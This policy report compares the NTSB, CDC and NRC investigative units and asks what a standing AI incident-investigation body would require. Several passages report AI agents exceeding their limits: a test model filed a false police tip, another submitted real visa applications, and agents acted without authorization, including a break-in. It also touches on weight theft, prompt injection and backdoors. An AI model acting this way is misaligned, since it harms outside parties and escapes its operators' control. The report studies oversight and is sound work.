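# Standing rapid-response investigative units and what an AI equivalent would require

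## What standing investigative units do, and which AI events would call for one

A standing investigative unit hires and trains investigators before any emergency occurs and keeps them on call. Its purpose is to get them to the evidence within hours and to find out why an event happened. The best-known American example is the go-team of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates civil transport accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) keeps epidemiologists ready for disease outbreaks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends teams to events at the reactors it licenses. Artificial intelligence has no comparable body, although AI developers disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 that outsiders would have had reason to examine.

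### The first day, with a team and without one

Just after midnight on 30 January 2025, the NTSB announced that it had launched a go-team to investigate an air collision at Washington, D.C., and that investigators would reach the scene overnight, VPM reported in *The National Transportation Safety Board has launched an investigation* (2025). A duty rotation makes this speed possible. Specialists from across the agency take turns being reachable 24 hours a day, according to the NTSB. Most do not pack a suitcase in advance, because the wreckage may be in Florida or Alaska, but they have their tools, hard hats and steel-toed shoes.

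The NTSB sets up a command post as near the scene as it can, most often in a hotel. When the team arrives, it holds an organizational meeting to name the parties (the companies, unions and agencies that will supply experts for fact-finding) and divide the work among groups (NTSB, 2024). The investigators meet again every evening, without the parties' lawyers or press officers. Meanwhile, the agency sends the flight recorders to Washington for readout. Under the NTSB's *Media Resources*, officials who brief reporters give facts but do not interpret them.

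Three AI incidents in 2026, by contrast, took more than two months to be detected, disclosed or confirmed. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard of it in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A TechRadar opinion column by a security vendor's co-founder, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, puts the time to detection at 72 days. It also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The writer's firm has a commercial interest in alarm about such events, but the 72-day figure comes from Anthropic and fits Hoefer's dates.

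A standing team would not have removed all of this delay, because most of the Philadelphia gap passed before anyone knew there was something to investigate, whereas a plane crash is obvious at once. A team could change what happens after discovery, when at present the developer holds nearly all the relevant records, chooses what to examine and writes the account that everyone else reads. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, describe a "detection asymmetry" in which early signs of most AI incidents are visible almost only to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. They add that other fields have independent investigative bodies whose verified findings carry authority, but that AI incident data has no such verification.

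### Standing units and rosters

The alternative to a standing unit is a roster of trained people who hold other jobs and come together only when an event occurs. A roster should cost less in quiet years, but it takes longer to assemble, and some of its members may work for the company whose product is being investigated.

An organization can combine permanent investigators with people who have other jobs to return to. The NTSB employs its own specialists, but each of them leads a working group of people from the parties to the investigation, such as the airline, the engine manufacturer and the pilots' union.

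The choice depends heavily on how often events occur. The NTSB, in *The Investigative Process*, counts about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 in rail, highway, marine and pipeline transport, so its investigators have cases to work on when no go-team is out. The numbers for AI are much less certain. The TechRadar columnist counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by AI agents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. They range from the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to a batch of unfinished visa applications. One season of disclosures is not enough to establish a steady yearly caseload.

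### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

Several kinds of official work on a serious event, and "response" is often used for what all of them do. Strictly, incident response means stopping and repairing an event in progress. For an errant AI agent, that includes shutting it down and revoking any credentials it obtained. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the federal standards agency, treats incident reporting, the formal notification of a designated government body, as a separate activity. A report may lead to a response or an investigation, but it is distinct from both.

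Safety investigators try to find out why an event happened so that others can avoid repeating it. Their main product is recommendations. The NTSB has no regulatory or enforcement powers, and neither its analysis nor its finding of probable cause can be used as evidence in court. The stated reason for these limits is to keep its investigations focused solely on safety.

In American transport, regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the NTSB, make and enforce binding rules and handle day-to-day oversight. They assist the NTSB during an investigation but do not run it, which leaves the NTSB free to find fault with them.

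A criminal investigation looks for a person who broke the law and collects evidence that will stand up at trial.

The false police tip shows how one event can involve all four. Incident responders had to stop the model and withdraw the tip. Safety investigators would need to find out why a model under test could reach a live police website and why nobody noticed for ten weeks. Regulators would consider whether developers should face a deadline for telling the people affected. Prosecutors would consider whether anyone committed an offence, which is not obvious when no human told the model to act.

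The jobs also conflict. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Such a report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help prevent the next incident. Engineers who expect their statements to be used in court have a reason to say less, so a body that combines two of these jobs may do the safety investigation worse.

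The main American models divide the work in different ways:

- The NTSB is an independent investigator with its own legal powers.
- The CDC gives technical help by invitation, through short field investigations that it calls Epi-Aids, and the health authority that asked for help stays in charge.
- The NRC is a regulator that investigates events at the facilities it licenses, with three kinds of team (special inspection, augmented inspection team and incident investigation team) that it chooses, in the words of its inspector general, NRC OIG (2023), "depending upon the level of response required."

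### Control incidents and near misses

At least four kinds of AI event could justify sending a team: an agent acting outside its limits, large-scale misuse, the theft of a model, and the failure of a system that many others depend on. Here, an agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

The United States now has official definitions for errant AI agents. On 16 October 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order tells agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA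 Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It describes a near miss as an event that falls short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

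An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into someone else's computers causes both. An agent causes only a control incident when it takes an unauthorized action such as moving a physical actuator, making a payment or writing to outsiders. An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

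In a clear example from Hoefer, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. No one had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised.

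In this definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides text in a web page and an agent obeys it (a prompt injection), the agent's action counts as instructed under the guidance. So does the action of a model through a backdoor that someone deliberately built into it. The TechRadar columnist objects that this leaves a blind spot for the affected companies, to whom the cause makes little difference.

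The definition is also hard to use as an activation rule, which sets out which events send a team and who decides. On the first day, nobody may know whether an agent acted alone or followed a planted instruction, and finding out is a large part of the investigation. A unit authorized to examine only control incidents would need the answer to its main question before it could leave. The definition works better for sorting cases afterwards, and NIST seems to be moving toward a similar sorting. It is considering one part of its revised guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

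### Events that the definition leaves out

People carry out large-scale misuse, so it is not a control incident. Gomez and colleagues cite a state-sponsored group, linked to China, that used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against infrastructure in several countries. They also cite thousands of unconnected users who had xAI's Grok produce sexualized images of people, some of them minors, without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. No single image would prompt a team to deploy, and the scale of the harm is visible only in the total.

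Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numerical values that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can run. The developer may detect the theft but have no way to see what the thief does next, so a rule that applies only after harm is confirmed will apply late. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results.

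In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices. National cyber-response teams cooperate under protocols that assume an attacker, but this failure didn't involve one. A widely used AI model could cause a similar failure, because the many businesses relying on it would share its faults.

### A proposed test for escalation

Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed published attempt to sort such events. Their framework is for deciding when an incident should go beyond national handling to international coordination, but most of it would also apply to activating an American unit. They narrowed 27 candidate dimensions to eight criteria, which an assessor considers in order.

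| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | A confident "no" ends the matter; in doubtful cases the incident stays in while evidence comes in |
| 2 | Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The framework excludes none |
| 3 | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment; or does the developer lack confirmed ability to correct or stop its system? | Any "yes": escalate at once |
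| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with another in the past 30, 60 or 90 days (the window depends on the type of cause)? | If so, assess the incidents together and add up the harm |
| 5 | Has harm in a recognized category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6 | Does containing or answering its spread across borders require international coordination? | Escalate |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries that require coordination? | Escalate |
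| 8 | Has a near miss or hazard revealed a risk without adequate safeguards? | Alert others; otherwise discard |

Step 3 matters most for a rapid-response unit because it can apply before any harm occurs. It is modeled on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must report regardless of apparent severity.

Step 7 suits the first day of an incident because it accounts for uncertainty. Gomez and colleagues define *D* as the fraction of the change from the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1. They estimate it separately for halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring the social state. If the harm has stopped but control is permanently lost, an incident can score near 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Early reports seldom establish the true value, so Step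 7 bases the decision on *D*<sub>ceiling</sub>, the highest value consistent with those reports.

The authors tried the framework on ten documented incidents, which resulted in five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard" decisions. Ten cases is a small test, and the authors concede that other assessors might judge some of them differently. A national unit would need to reword steps 6 and 7, perhaps to ask whether the event exceeds what the developer can credibly investigate alone.

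On this test, the State Department forms case would probably rate no more than an alert. It meets the October definition of a control incident, but it did little damage and, as far as the public record shows, Anthropic could stop the model at any time. A unit that sent a full team to every control incident would spend much of its time on events this small, so it would probably need to grade its responses, as the NRC does.

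### Five questions for comparing units

Rapid-response units differ in who activates them, who leads, what access the team has, who staffs it and how soon it can warn others. The NTSB launches its own go-teams, each led by a senior career investigator called the investigator-in-charge. A CDC Epi-Aid begins with a request from an official with authority for public health, and the agency's *Requesting an Epi-Aid* (2026) requires a written invitation once CDC has agreed that it can help. The requesting authority then leads the work and generally keeps control of the data. Access therefore depends on the host's consent, which would be awkward if the host were an AI company under scrutiny. Teams can be staffed by a standing unit or from a roster.

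The NTSB may issue safety recommendations before an investigation ends and may mark some of them urgent. A recommendation need not concern the accident's probable cause, so investigators who find a dangerous part in the first week can warn other operators before they have determined what caused the crash.

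## How an NTSB go-team is launched and led

The NTSB can send a team to an accident without an invitation from the company involved or the state where it happened. A few NTSB officials decide whether to send one in a conference call, usually outside office hours. The people on call should be at the airport about two hours after they are notified.

### From the first call to departure

News of a major accident reaches the NTSB's 24-hour Response Operations Center. Sumwalt, who sat on the agency's five-member Board from 2006 to 2021 and chaired it from 2017, recalls receiving texts that told him to expect a call with the center in 15 minutes. Senior officials use the "Chairman's Call," as the agency knows it, to review the available facts and decide whether to send a full go-team and whether a Board member will travel with it. A second call may follow to settle the team's size and transport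 and how much help it needs from the agency's legal, press and family-assistance staff.

The written procedure in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), which is non-binding guidance for staff, puts the decision one level lower. The director of the Office of Aviation Safety decides in consultation with the chairman or a senior manager. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also authorizes the directors for aviation, for highways, and for railroads, pipelines and hazardous materials to order an investigation. Neither route requires waiting for a Board vote.

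These officials often have to work from incomplete or mistaken reports, so the manual tells them to err toward sending too many specialists. If they are unsure whether the team needs a particular expert, that person travels, and the investigator-in-charge (IIC) can send them home later. The officials also weigh the number of deaths, the type of aircraft, earlier accidents of the same type, the weather, public interest and the specialists' workloads. An accident involving a large airliner or a new type of aircraft normally gets a large team.

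Other accidents need only part of a full go-team. For a runway collision, the NTSB would normally send specialists in air traffic control and operations, and perhaps one in human performance. On a small team, one investigator may cover several fields, such as an "airworthiness" chairman responsible for structures, systems, engines and maintenance records.

While the team prepares to leave, at least one investigator from the nearest regional office typically goes straight to the scene. This job, which the agency calls "stakedown", is to make clear to police, reporters and local officials that the NTSB is in charge, and to collect information until the IIC arrives. The investigator may tell reporters who is coming and when, but nothing about the accident.

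The team travels together when it can, preferably on a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) jet. Sumwalt preferred these aircraft because they fit the team's schedule, reach airports that airlines do not serve, and give investigators somewhere to plan on the way. In 2002 the largest had 16 seats and the smaller ones five or six. When seats are short, the manual gives priority to the structures and systems specialists, who oversee work at the wreckage, and to the operations specialist, who deals with the airline and the pilots' union. Others take a scheduled flight or drive, and investigators once walked to a fatal smoke accident in the subway station beneath their building.

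Travel can take up much of the first day. NTSB investigators were examining an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in Portland, Oregon, less than 22 hours after a door plug blew out of it in January 2024, according to *Fly By*, by the InvestigateTV reporters Featherston and Sterman.

### What the law requires and what the agency chooses

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the NTSB has little choice about aviation accidents and almost complete choice about road accidents.

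| Mode | The NTSB must investigate | The NTSB may choose to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Every accident involving a civil aircraft, including a collision with a military one; accidents to government aircraft other than those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Incidents that fall short of an accident |
| Railroad | Accidents with a death or substantial property damage; accidents and incidents involving a passenger train | Most grade-crossing and trespasser cases, unless passengers or crew of a passenger train die or suffer serious injury |
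| Highway | None | Any accident it selects, alongside the state's own investigation |
| Pipeline | Accidents with a death, substantial property damage or significant environmental injury | Others, under the general clause in the last row |
| Marine | Major casualties, as defined in rules written jointly with the Coast Guard's parent department | Others, under the general clause in the last row |
| Any mode | None | An accident that the Board considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem, or whose investigation would serve the purposes of the law |

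Even a mandatory category can be hard to apply on the first day. The NTSB defines an aircraft accident as an event in which someone is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time the first person boards intending to fly and the time the last one leaves. If nobody is killed or seriously injured, it may take several days to establish whether the damage was substantial.

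A mandatory rule can also require more investigations than the staff can handle. When Chapman (2022) told Congress that the agency needed more investigators, the NTSB had 15 railroad investigators and had to investigate every accident involving a passenger train. In May 2024 Congress narrowed the requirement, letting the agency choose whether to investigate most trespasser and grade-crossing cases.

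Even when these provisions require an investigation, they do not require the NTSB to send anyone to the scene, so launching a go-team is discretionary. The Board's general duty is to "investigate or have investigated" an accident, and it may ask the Secretary of Transportation to establish the facts if nobody has alleged that the government was at fault. Featherston and Sterman found in NTSB records from 2015 to 2023 that the agency initially marked an average of only 14.1 percent of its aviation cases each year for an on-scene investigator.

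The reporters also found that NTSB investigators did not travel to at least 21.8 percent of fatal aviation accidents in an average year. The pandemic raised that figure, because in 2020 they did not travel to 77.3 percent of them. If the 21.8 percent is a simple average of the nine yearly rates, the average for the other eight years was about 15 percent.

An NTSB manual that the reporters obtained lists the considerations behind these decisions. Some concern safety, such as the number of deaths and whether the accident involves a known problem. Others are the likelihood of media attention and the fame of the people on board. Agency officials told the reporters that they prioritize events likely to produce recommendations for the whole industry. Public attention has some use as a criterion for a body that depends on public trust, but it may draw investigators away from an obscure accident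 from which they could learn more.

### Who travels

According to the NTSB, the core of an aviation team covers eight specialties. The operations specialist reconstructs the flight and the crew's duties over the preceding days. The structures specialist documents the wreckage and calculates the angle of impact, which indicates the aircraft's course and attitude before it hit. The powerplants specialist examines the engines and propellers, and the systems specialist examines the hydraulics, electrics, instruments and flight controls. Another investigator assembles the radar data and the controllers' conversations with the pilots. A meteorologist collects weather records from a broad area around the scene, sometimes including records from local television stations.

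The last two specialties concern people. Human performance covers anything that might have contributed to an error, such as fatigue, medication, training, workload and equipment design. Survival factors covers injuries, evacuation, and the work of the fire and rescue crews.

The team's makeup depends on the mode of transport. A railroad investigation needs specialists in track and signals, and a highway investigation needs specialists in vehicles and road engineering. Specialists in weather, human performance and survival factors work on accidents of every kind.

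A major launch also includes a press officer and a specialist in transportation disaster assistance, who coordinates federal help for survivors and families. A Board member usually comes as the official spokesperson. Sumwalt, who went on 36 launches in this role, tried to make sure families heard news from the agency before seeing it on television. He recalls that on his way to the site of a Southwest Airlines emergency landing, he mistakenly told reporters about a passenger's death before it was public, and the airline's share price dropped immediately.

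A full aviation team has about a dozen people, though the number varies. This estimate counts one person for each specialty, plus the IIC, the Board member, the press officer and the family-assistance specialist. The 2002 manual provided for 13 specialties, including recorder experts, who normally work from Washington. NTSB staff are a minority of the people working on a major aviation investigation, which could involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen outside organizations. The manual advises the IIC to find a meeting room for 100 to 150 people.

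### The investigator-in-charge

Under federal regulations, the investigator-in-charge (IIC) controls the field phase "even when a Board Member is present" and supervises everyone involved on scene, including people the NTSB does not employ. Reporters often assume that the Board member leads the investigation. The IIC continues to manage it until the Board adopts its report.

The NTSB separates the investigation from its politically appointed leadership. The president nominates Board members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*. At the end of the investigation, they vote on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the staff's draft. The investigator-in-charge, a senior career employee, decides how to collect the facts they base those votes on.

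The IIC's authority has limits. If a participant disagrees with the leader of a working group, the IIC raises it with that participant's organization. If they cannot settle it, they refer it to the head of the Major Investigations Division and then to senior management. The IIC also has no control over the emergency response. The NTSB is not a first responder, so its investigators work within the local incident command and must collect evidence without hindering the rescue.

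### Working groups and the party system

NTSB specialists chair the working groups, and the investigator-in-charge (IIC) chooses the parties whose experts staff them. The FAA is the only party with a right to take part in an aviation investigation, and the Coast Guard has the same right in a marine one.

A party has to send its own technical employees. Most participants must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, acknowledging that they may not withhold relevant information and that their organization may lose its party status for breaking the rules. The agency excludes lawyers, insurers and representatives of claimants, and almost always refuses outside consultants. It also excludes, as far as practicable, employees who were directly involved in the accident.

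A group's main product on scene is a set of field notes. Every member signs the notes and writes any objections on them. The group's chairman and members cannot leave until the IIC has approved the notes. As a result, the airline, the manufacturer and the union agree on a common record of the facts, or put their disagreement in writing, before any of them knows what the NTSB will conclude.

Group members report information to the IIC through their group's chairman. They may not share it with colleagues at their company who are outside the investigation unless the IIC approves. The IIC can allow an exception for public safety, for example if a manufacturer needs to warn other airlines about a part. A party that conducts an internal review of the accident must tell the IIC and hand over the findings.

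Parties may later submit their own analysis and proposed findings, but NTSB staff carry out the official analysis alone. No other agency may take part in deciding the probable cause.

### Legal powers

Investigators rely on legal duties that apply before they arrive. From the moment of the accident, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders, and its operating and maintenance records. Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, prevent further damage, or protect the public, and anyone who moves it should, if possible, record the original positions with sketches and photographs. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the NTSB releases it from this duty.

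Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, an investigator who shows credentials and a written notice once on scene may enter the property and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". The investigator may also inspect related records, facilities and processes during reasonable hours. Only the Board decides how to test the evidence, who performs each test and who watches. This stops a manufacturer from dismantling its own failed part before anyone else has examined it.

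Congress expanded the NTSB's powers in 2024, allowing it to require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recordings and whatever information it needs to decode them. The NTSB can also demand design specifications and performance data to run its own physics-based simulations, so it depends less on a manufacturer's account of how its product behaves. This is probably the closest existing parallel to what an AI investigator would need, since an AI agent's logs may mean little without information about the system that produced them.

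If someone refuses to cooperate, the NTSB can issue a subpoena for testimony or evidence anywhere in the country. It cannot punish a refusal itself, so it must bring a civil action in a federal district court, which can treat continued refusal as contempt. Each witness may bring one representative to an interview. The representative can be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or argue on behalf of the witness's employer.

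The NTSB's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies in every mode except marine, where separate legal provisions govern its relations with the Coast Guard. The NTSB has first access to wreckage, information and witnesses. Other agencies may still investigate, and they and the NTSB must share what they learn in good time. If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB chairman, finds reasonable signs of an intentional criminal act, the FBI takes priority, though the NTSB may continue its own investigation.

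A similar rule would suit an AI unit that cannot yet tell whether a person directed an agent. The safety investigation could begin at once and would lose priority only if evidence of intent appeared.

### A first week: the collision near Reagan National

On the night of 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The law required the NTSB to investigate, with the military authorities participating, because one of the aircraft was civil. The investigators did not have far to go, since the FAA jets that usually carry go-teams fly from a hangar at Reagan National.

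The accident also made the party system awkward from the start. The FAA ran the airport's control tower, so investigators had to examine the conduct of an agency that had an automatic right to join the investigation. The FAA also held much of the evidence, including the radar data and the controllers' recordings.

The checklist for the investigator-in-charge (IIC) in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* sets out how the first week of a go-team investigation should run. On arrival, the IIC gets a briefing from the local commander and the regional investigator, asks about the recorders, and looks over the wreckage to judge how much work lies ahead. The first evidence to collect is whatever will not last, such as loose paperwork or ice on a wing.

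Work at the site then stops for the organizational meeting. Afterwards, some groups go to other locations, such as an air traffic control center or the airline's headquarters.

Each following day has the same pattern:

- At about 7:00 the IIC meets the NTSB specialists who chair the groups, and at about 7:45 the parties' coordinators.
- During the day the IIC visits the site several times, if possible, and reports to headquarters.
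- At the evening progress meeting, each chairman takes five to ten minutes to report the day's work, the next day's plans and any help the group needs.
- Afterwards the IIC helps the Board member prepare for the press conference.

The progress meeting begins at 18:00 on the first day and moves to 17:00 and then 16:00 later in the week. The manual sets the earlier times so that investigators can eat and sleep, since they work poorly when tired. The on-scene phase typically lasts four to ten days. After that, the powerplants group may follow an engine to a factory for dismantling, while the operations group visits the airline's training base.

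The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report, which contains facts but no analysis, after about a month. A final report may take one to two years, and since 2024 the agency has had to explain the delay to Congress if it takes longer than two. In the Reagan National case, the agency issued urgent recommendations in March 2025, long before the investigation was over.

### Conflicts of interest

Under the NTSB's party system, the companies with the most to lose from a finding help collect the evidence for it. A 2000 study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, found that the system works well enough in most cases. But Featherston and Sterman report that RAND also warned that the risk of civil litigation and the tension between the NTSB and the FAA could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to.

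The concern about litigation is reasonable. The rules forbid a party from using its participation to prepare for a lawsuit, but facts it learns may eventually be used in one. A manufacturer's engineers see the evidence long before the families of the dead do, and the families have no representative in the working groups.

In its guidance for parties, the NTSB replies that parties have "unique knowledge or technical expertise" that investigators need for a complete record. An engine maker, for example, knows its engine better than any government employee could. The agency also argues that involving companies improves safety, because a company that learns the facts early can start correcting a fault before the investigation ends. Both arguments are strong for a major accident, where NTSB specialists run the groups, control the tests and do the analysis alone.

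The party system may also be reliable partly because the parties are rivals. Each has reason to object if another blames its side, as the pilots' union does if the manufacturer blames the crew. An AI control incident that affects nobody outside the developer would lack this check, because the developer would be the only party, acting as manufacturer, operator and keeper of all the records. An AI unit would need more experts of its own, or independent ones, to do the work that rival parties do in aviation.

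The NTSB's argument from expertise is weaker for the many small accidents where it sends nobody and the FAA or others do the work on scene. The NTSB relies on them mainly because it has fewer than 100 investigators for all its aviation cases. John Goglia, a former Board member, told Featherston and Sterman that the NTSB risks missing critical details this way, and he disputes that FAA staff are an equal substitute. To stand in, an FAA employee must be an aviation safety inspector and have taken a basic course in accident investigation, while the NTSB expects its own recruits to have worked on several complex accidents. Joe Sedor, a senior adviser in the NTSB's aviation office, answered that the NTSB keeps control of every case and does "not delegate the investigation."

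A crash near Buffalo, New York, in October 2020 shows how hard it is to settle this dispute. A small plane went into a spiral dive, killing the lawyer Steve Barnes and his niece. The NTSB cited the pandemic and sent nobody, despite a request from two members of Congress. Its staff first examined the recovered wreckage about six weeks later, found no mechanical failure, and concluded the pilot had lost control "for undetermined reasons". Sedor says the agency lost no information by staying away. Barnes's partner, Ellen Sturm, believes whoever recovered the wreckage could have missed or mishandled something. Neither can prove their view because no NTSB investigator was at the crater.

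## How the CDC sends epidemiologists at a state's invitation

The CDC normally waits for an invitation before it sends investigators to an outbreak. Unlike an NTSB go-team, the CDC team works under the host's leadership. The invitation gives the team local knowledge and access to case records, but a slow or reluctant host can keep the team away.

### Why the CDC waits to be asked

In the United States, public health powers lie mainly with the states. State and local governments are primarily responsible for responding to emergencies and rely mainly on their own laws, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

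The U.S. Code's *Title 42, The Public Health and Welfare* allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the CDC, to give a state temporary assistance in a health emergency "at the request of the appropriate State or local authority". The assistance may last up to six months, though an earlier version of the law set the limit at 45 days, according to a Department of Justice opinion. The same section gives the Secretary a general duty to help states suppress communicable disease. That duty does not mention a request, so the invitation rule is partly the CDC's own policy.

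The federal government has stronger powers over diseases that cross borders. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, the main federal quarantine law, authorizes regulations to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The CDC can detain travelers who may carry certain listed diseases. Its director can also act inside a state whose measures are too weak to protect other states. These powers are for containing a disease, and investigators would probably lose the help of the people who hold the case records if they were used against a state's wishes.

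Federal facilities are another exception, because the agency that runs a prison, military base or Indian Health Service hospital can invite the CDC directly. CDC's *Guidelines for EPI-AID Investigations* (1993) still told staff to consult the state epidemiologist in these cases. On cruise ships, where state jurisdiction is less clear, the request can come from the CDC's own Vessel Sanitation Program.

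The CDC also accepts requests from territorial health authorities, elected leaders of federally recognized tribes and foreign health ministries. A city or county can ask directly, in coordination with its state, and the CDC commits to keeping the state informed and suitably involved. Under the stricter 1993 guidelines, a state official normally decided whether to invite the CDC, no matter who first asked for help. The current rules do not specify whether a state could block a county's request.

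### From the first call to the closing report

The 1993 guidelines, which the CDC revised in 1996, are the most detailed public account of how an Epi-Aid works. Some of the administrative procedures are obsolete, but the agency's current instructions begin with the same steps.

The official first contacts either a CDC specialist in the problem or the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), the two-year fellowship whose officers do much of the fieldwork. Staff monitor the program's request mailbox from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern time every day, according to CDC's *Requesting EIS Services*. In the 1990s, anyone who needed approval at night worked through a list of eight managers to call at home.

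The specialist and the EIS program decide together whether the CDC can help. Under the CDC's 1996 revision, the problem had to be important to public health, need a timely response, and call mainly for methods from epidemiology (the study of who falls ill, where, when and why). There also had to be no other source of support available, and the investigation had to help train an EIS officer. The NTSB's launch decision has no such training requirement. Managers also considered whether an EIS officer already posted in the state could do the work before they sent someone from Atlanta.

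**The written invitation.** Once the CDC agrees to help, the official emails a formal invitation. For example, in *Letter of Invitation* (2014), Gaul, Texas's state epidemiologist, asked for help with five suspected cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, among supervisors from a service organization working in the Dominican Republic. The organization had 147 volunteers and staff who were there or would go that summer.

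Gaul asked the CDC to identify the virus responsible, determine how many people had caught it, review the organization's symptom logs, survey the volunteers about their risks, and recommend preventive measures. A CDC division was already looking for an EIS officer when she wrote, so her letter did more to define the team's job than to start the response.

The CDC then writes an opening memorandum of two or three pages, called the Epi-1. Under the 1993 guidelines, staff had to submit a draft within 24 hours of the investigation receiving its number. The final version went to the CDC's director, its professional staff and every state epidemiologist. It described the problem, who had issued the invitation, who was traveling and what they hoped to find out.

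Because the state was in charge, the guidelines called for saying that an EIS officer went to "assist" or "join in" an investigation, never to "conduct" or "perform" one. They also discouraged any description of methods, since study plans often changed in the field.

A chart in the guidelines appears to allow one day between the request and departure. Epi-Aid funds generally paid only for travel, mainly by EIS officers and other trainees, for up to three weeks. An officer who had to leave outside office hours bought a ticket with a charge card or cash and completed the travel order later.

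On arrival, the officer met the officials who had asked for help and agreed with them on how often to talk. The officer also called a CDC supervisor daily. The CDC generally treated an Epi-Aid as an emergency response rather than research, so an ethics board usually didn't have to review it. Federal data collection requires clearance from the White House budget office, which the CDC had obtained in advance for Epi-Aids that collected data for no more than 30 days. An AI unit could also save time by settling routine permissions before an emergency.

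Before leaving, the officer briefed the host on the findings and recommendations. A written report followed within 14 days of the officer's return. It described what people knew at the start, what the team did and recommended, and what work remained. The host received a copy, but the CDC treated the report as internal, though outsiders could request it under freedom of information law.

The public may wait much longer than the host for findings. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 394 of 807 Epi-Aids, or 48.8 percent, had led to a publication by June 2015. The median time from the start of an investigation to publication was 196 days in the CDC's weekly bulletin and 828 days in a journal. The NTSB, by comparison, usually publishes its preliminary facts after about a month.

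### How many Epi-Aids there are

The CDC carried out its first Epi-Aid in 1946 and had completed more than 3,300 by May 1996. Coronado and colleagues put the later total above 5,000. They examined 807 investigations from 2005 to 2014, an average of about 81 a year. The yearly number ranged from 62 in 2007 to 104 in 2009, when an influenza pandemic accounted for more than a quarter of that year's investigations.

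Most teams are much smaller than an NTSB go-team. Coronado and colleagues found an average of two EIS officers per Epi-Aid, not counting other CDC staff. The average rose from one in 2005 to four in 2014, when the largest deployment had 22 officers. The increase may not have lasted, because 2014 included the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and several other large responses.

About 22 percent of the investigations were not about infectious disease, and 20 percent were international. *Examples of applied public health*, a review of the CDC's environmental health work from 2006 to 2015, lists 110 Epi-Aids, including 37 on toxic chemicals and 25 on natural or human-caused disasters.

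These totals leave out much of the agency's fieldwork. EIS officers posted to state and local health departments, and other CDC staff assigned there and abroad, take part in another 600 to 800 field investigations a year. The CDC uses other arrangements for its largest emergencies, such as the Ebola response, for which about 2,000 staff had made more than 2,500 deployments by November 2015.

Coronado and colleagues measured how long publication took but not how long teams took to arrive, so the usual delay between a request and the first day in the field is unclear.

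### Measles in South Carolina

South Carolina's measles outbreak began in October 2025 near Spartanburg, in the state's northwest. Healthbeat's *Inside the largest US measles outbreak in decades* used internal state records to show that the first 12 known infections were in four households. The health department estimated that about 90 percent of cases were in a Ukrainian- and Russian-speaking community of around 15,000 people.

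The CDC helped from a distance long before it sent a team. From 19 December, the state's case lists included the date it learned of each infection. CDC modelers used those dates to estimate how many recent cases were still missing from the lists, a technique called nowcasting. *Use of Nowcasting to Estimate Real-Time Transmission Trends During a Measles Outbreak* (Miller, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's provisional figures suggested a decline before Christmas, but the outbreak was probably growing, according to the model. Partly because of these estimates, the state kept staffing high over the holidays and began hiring more people.

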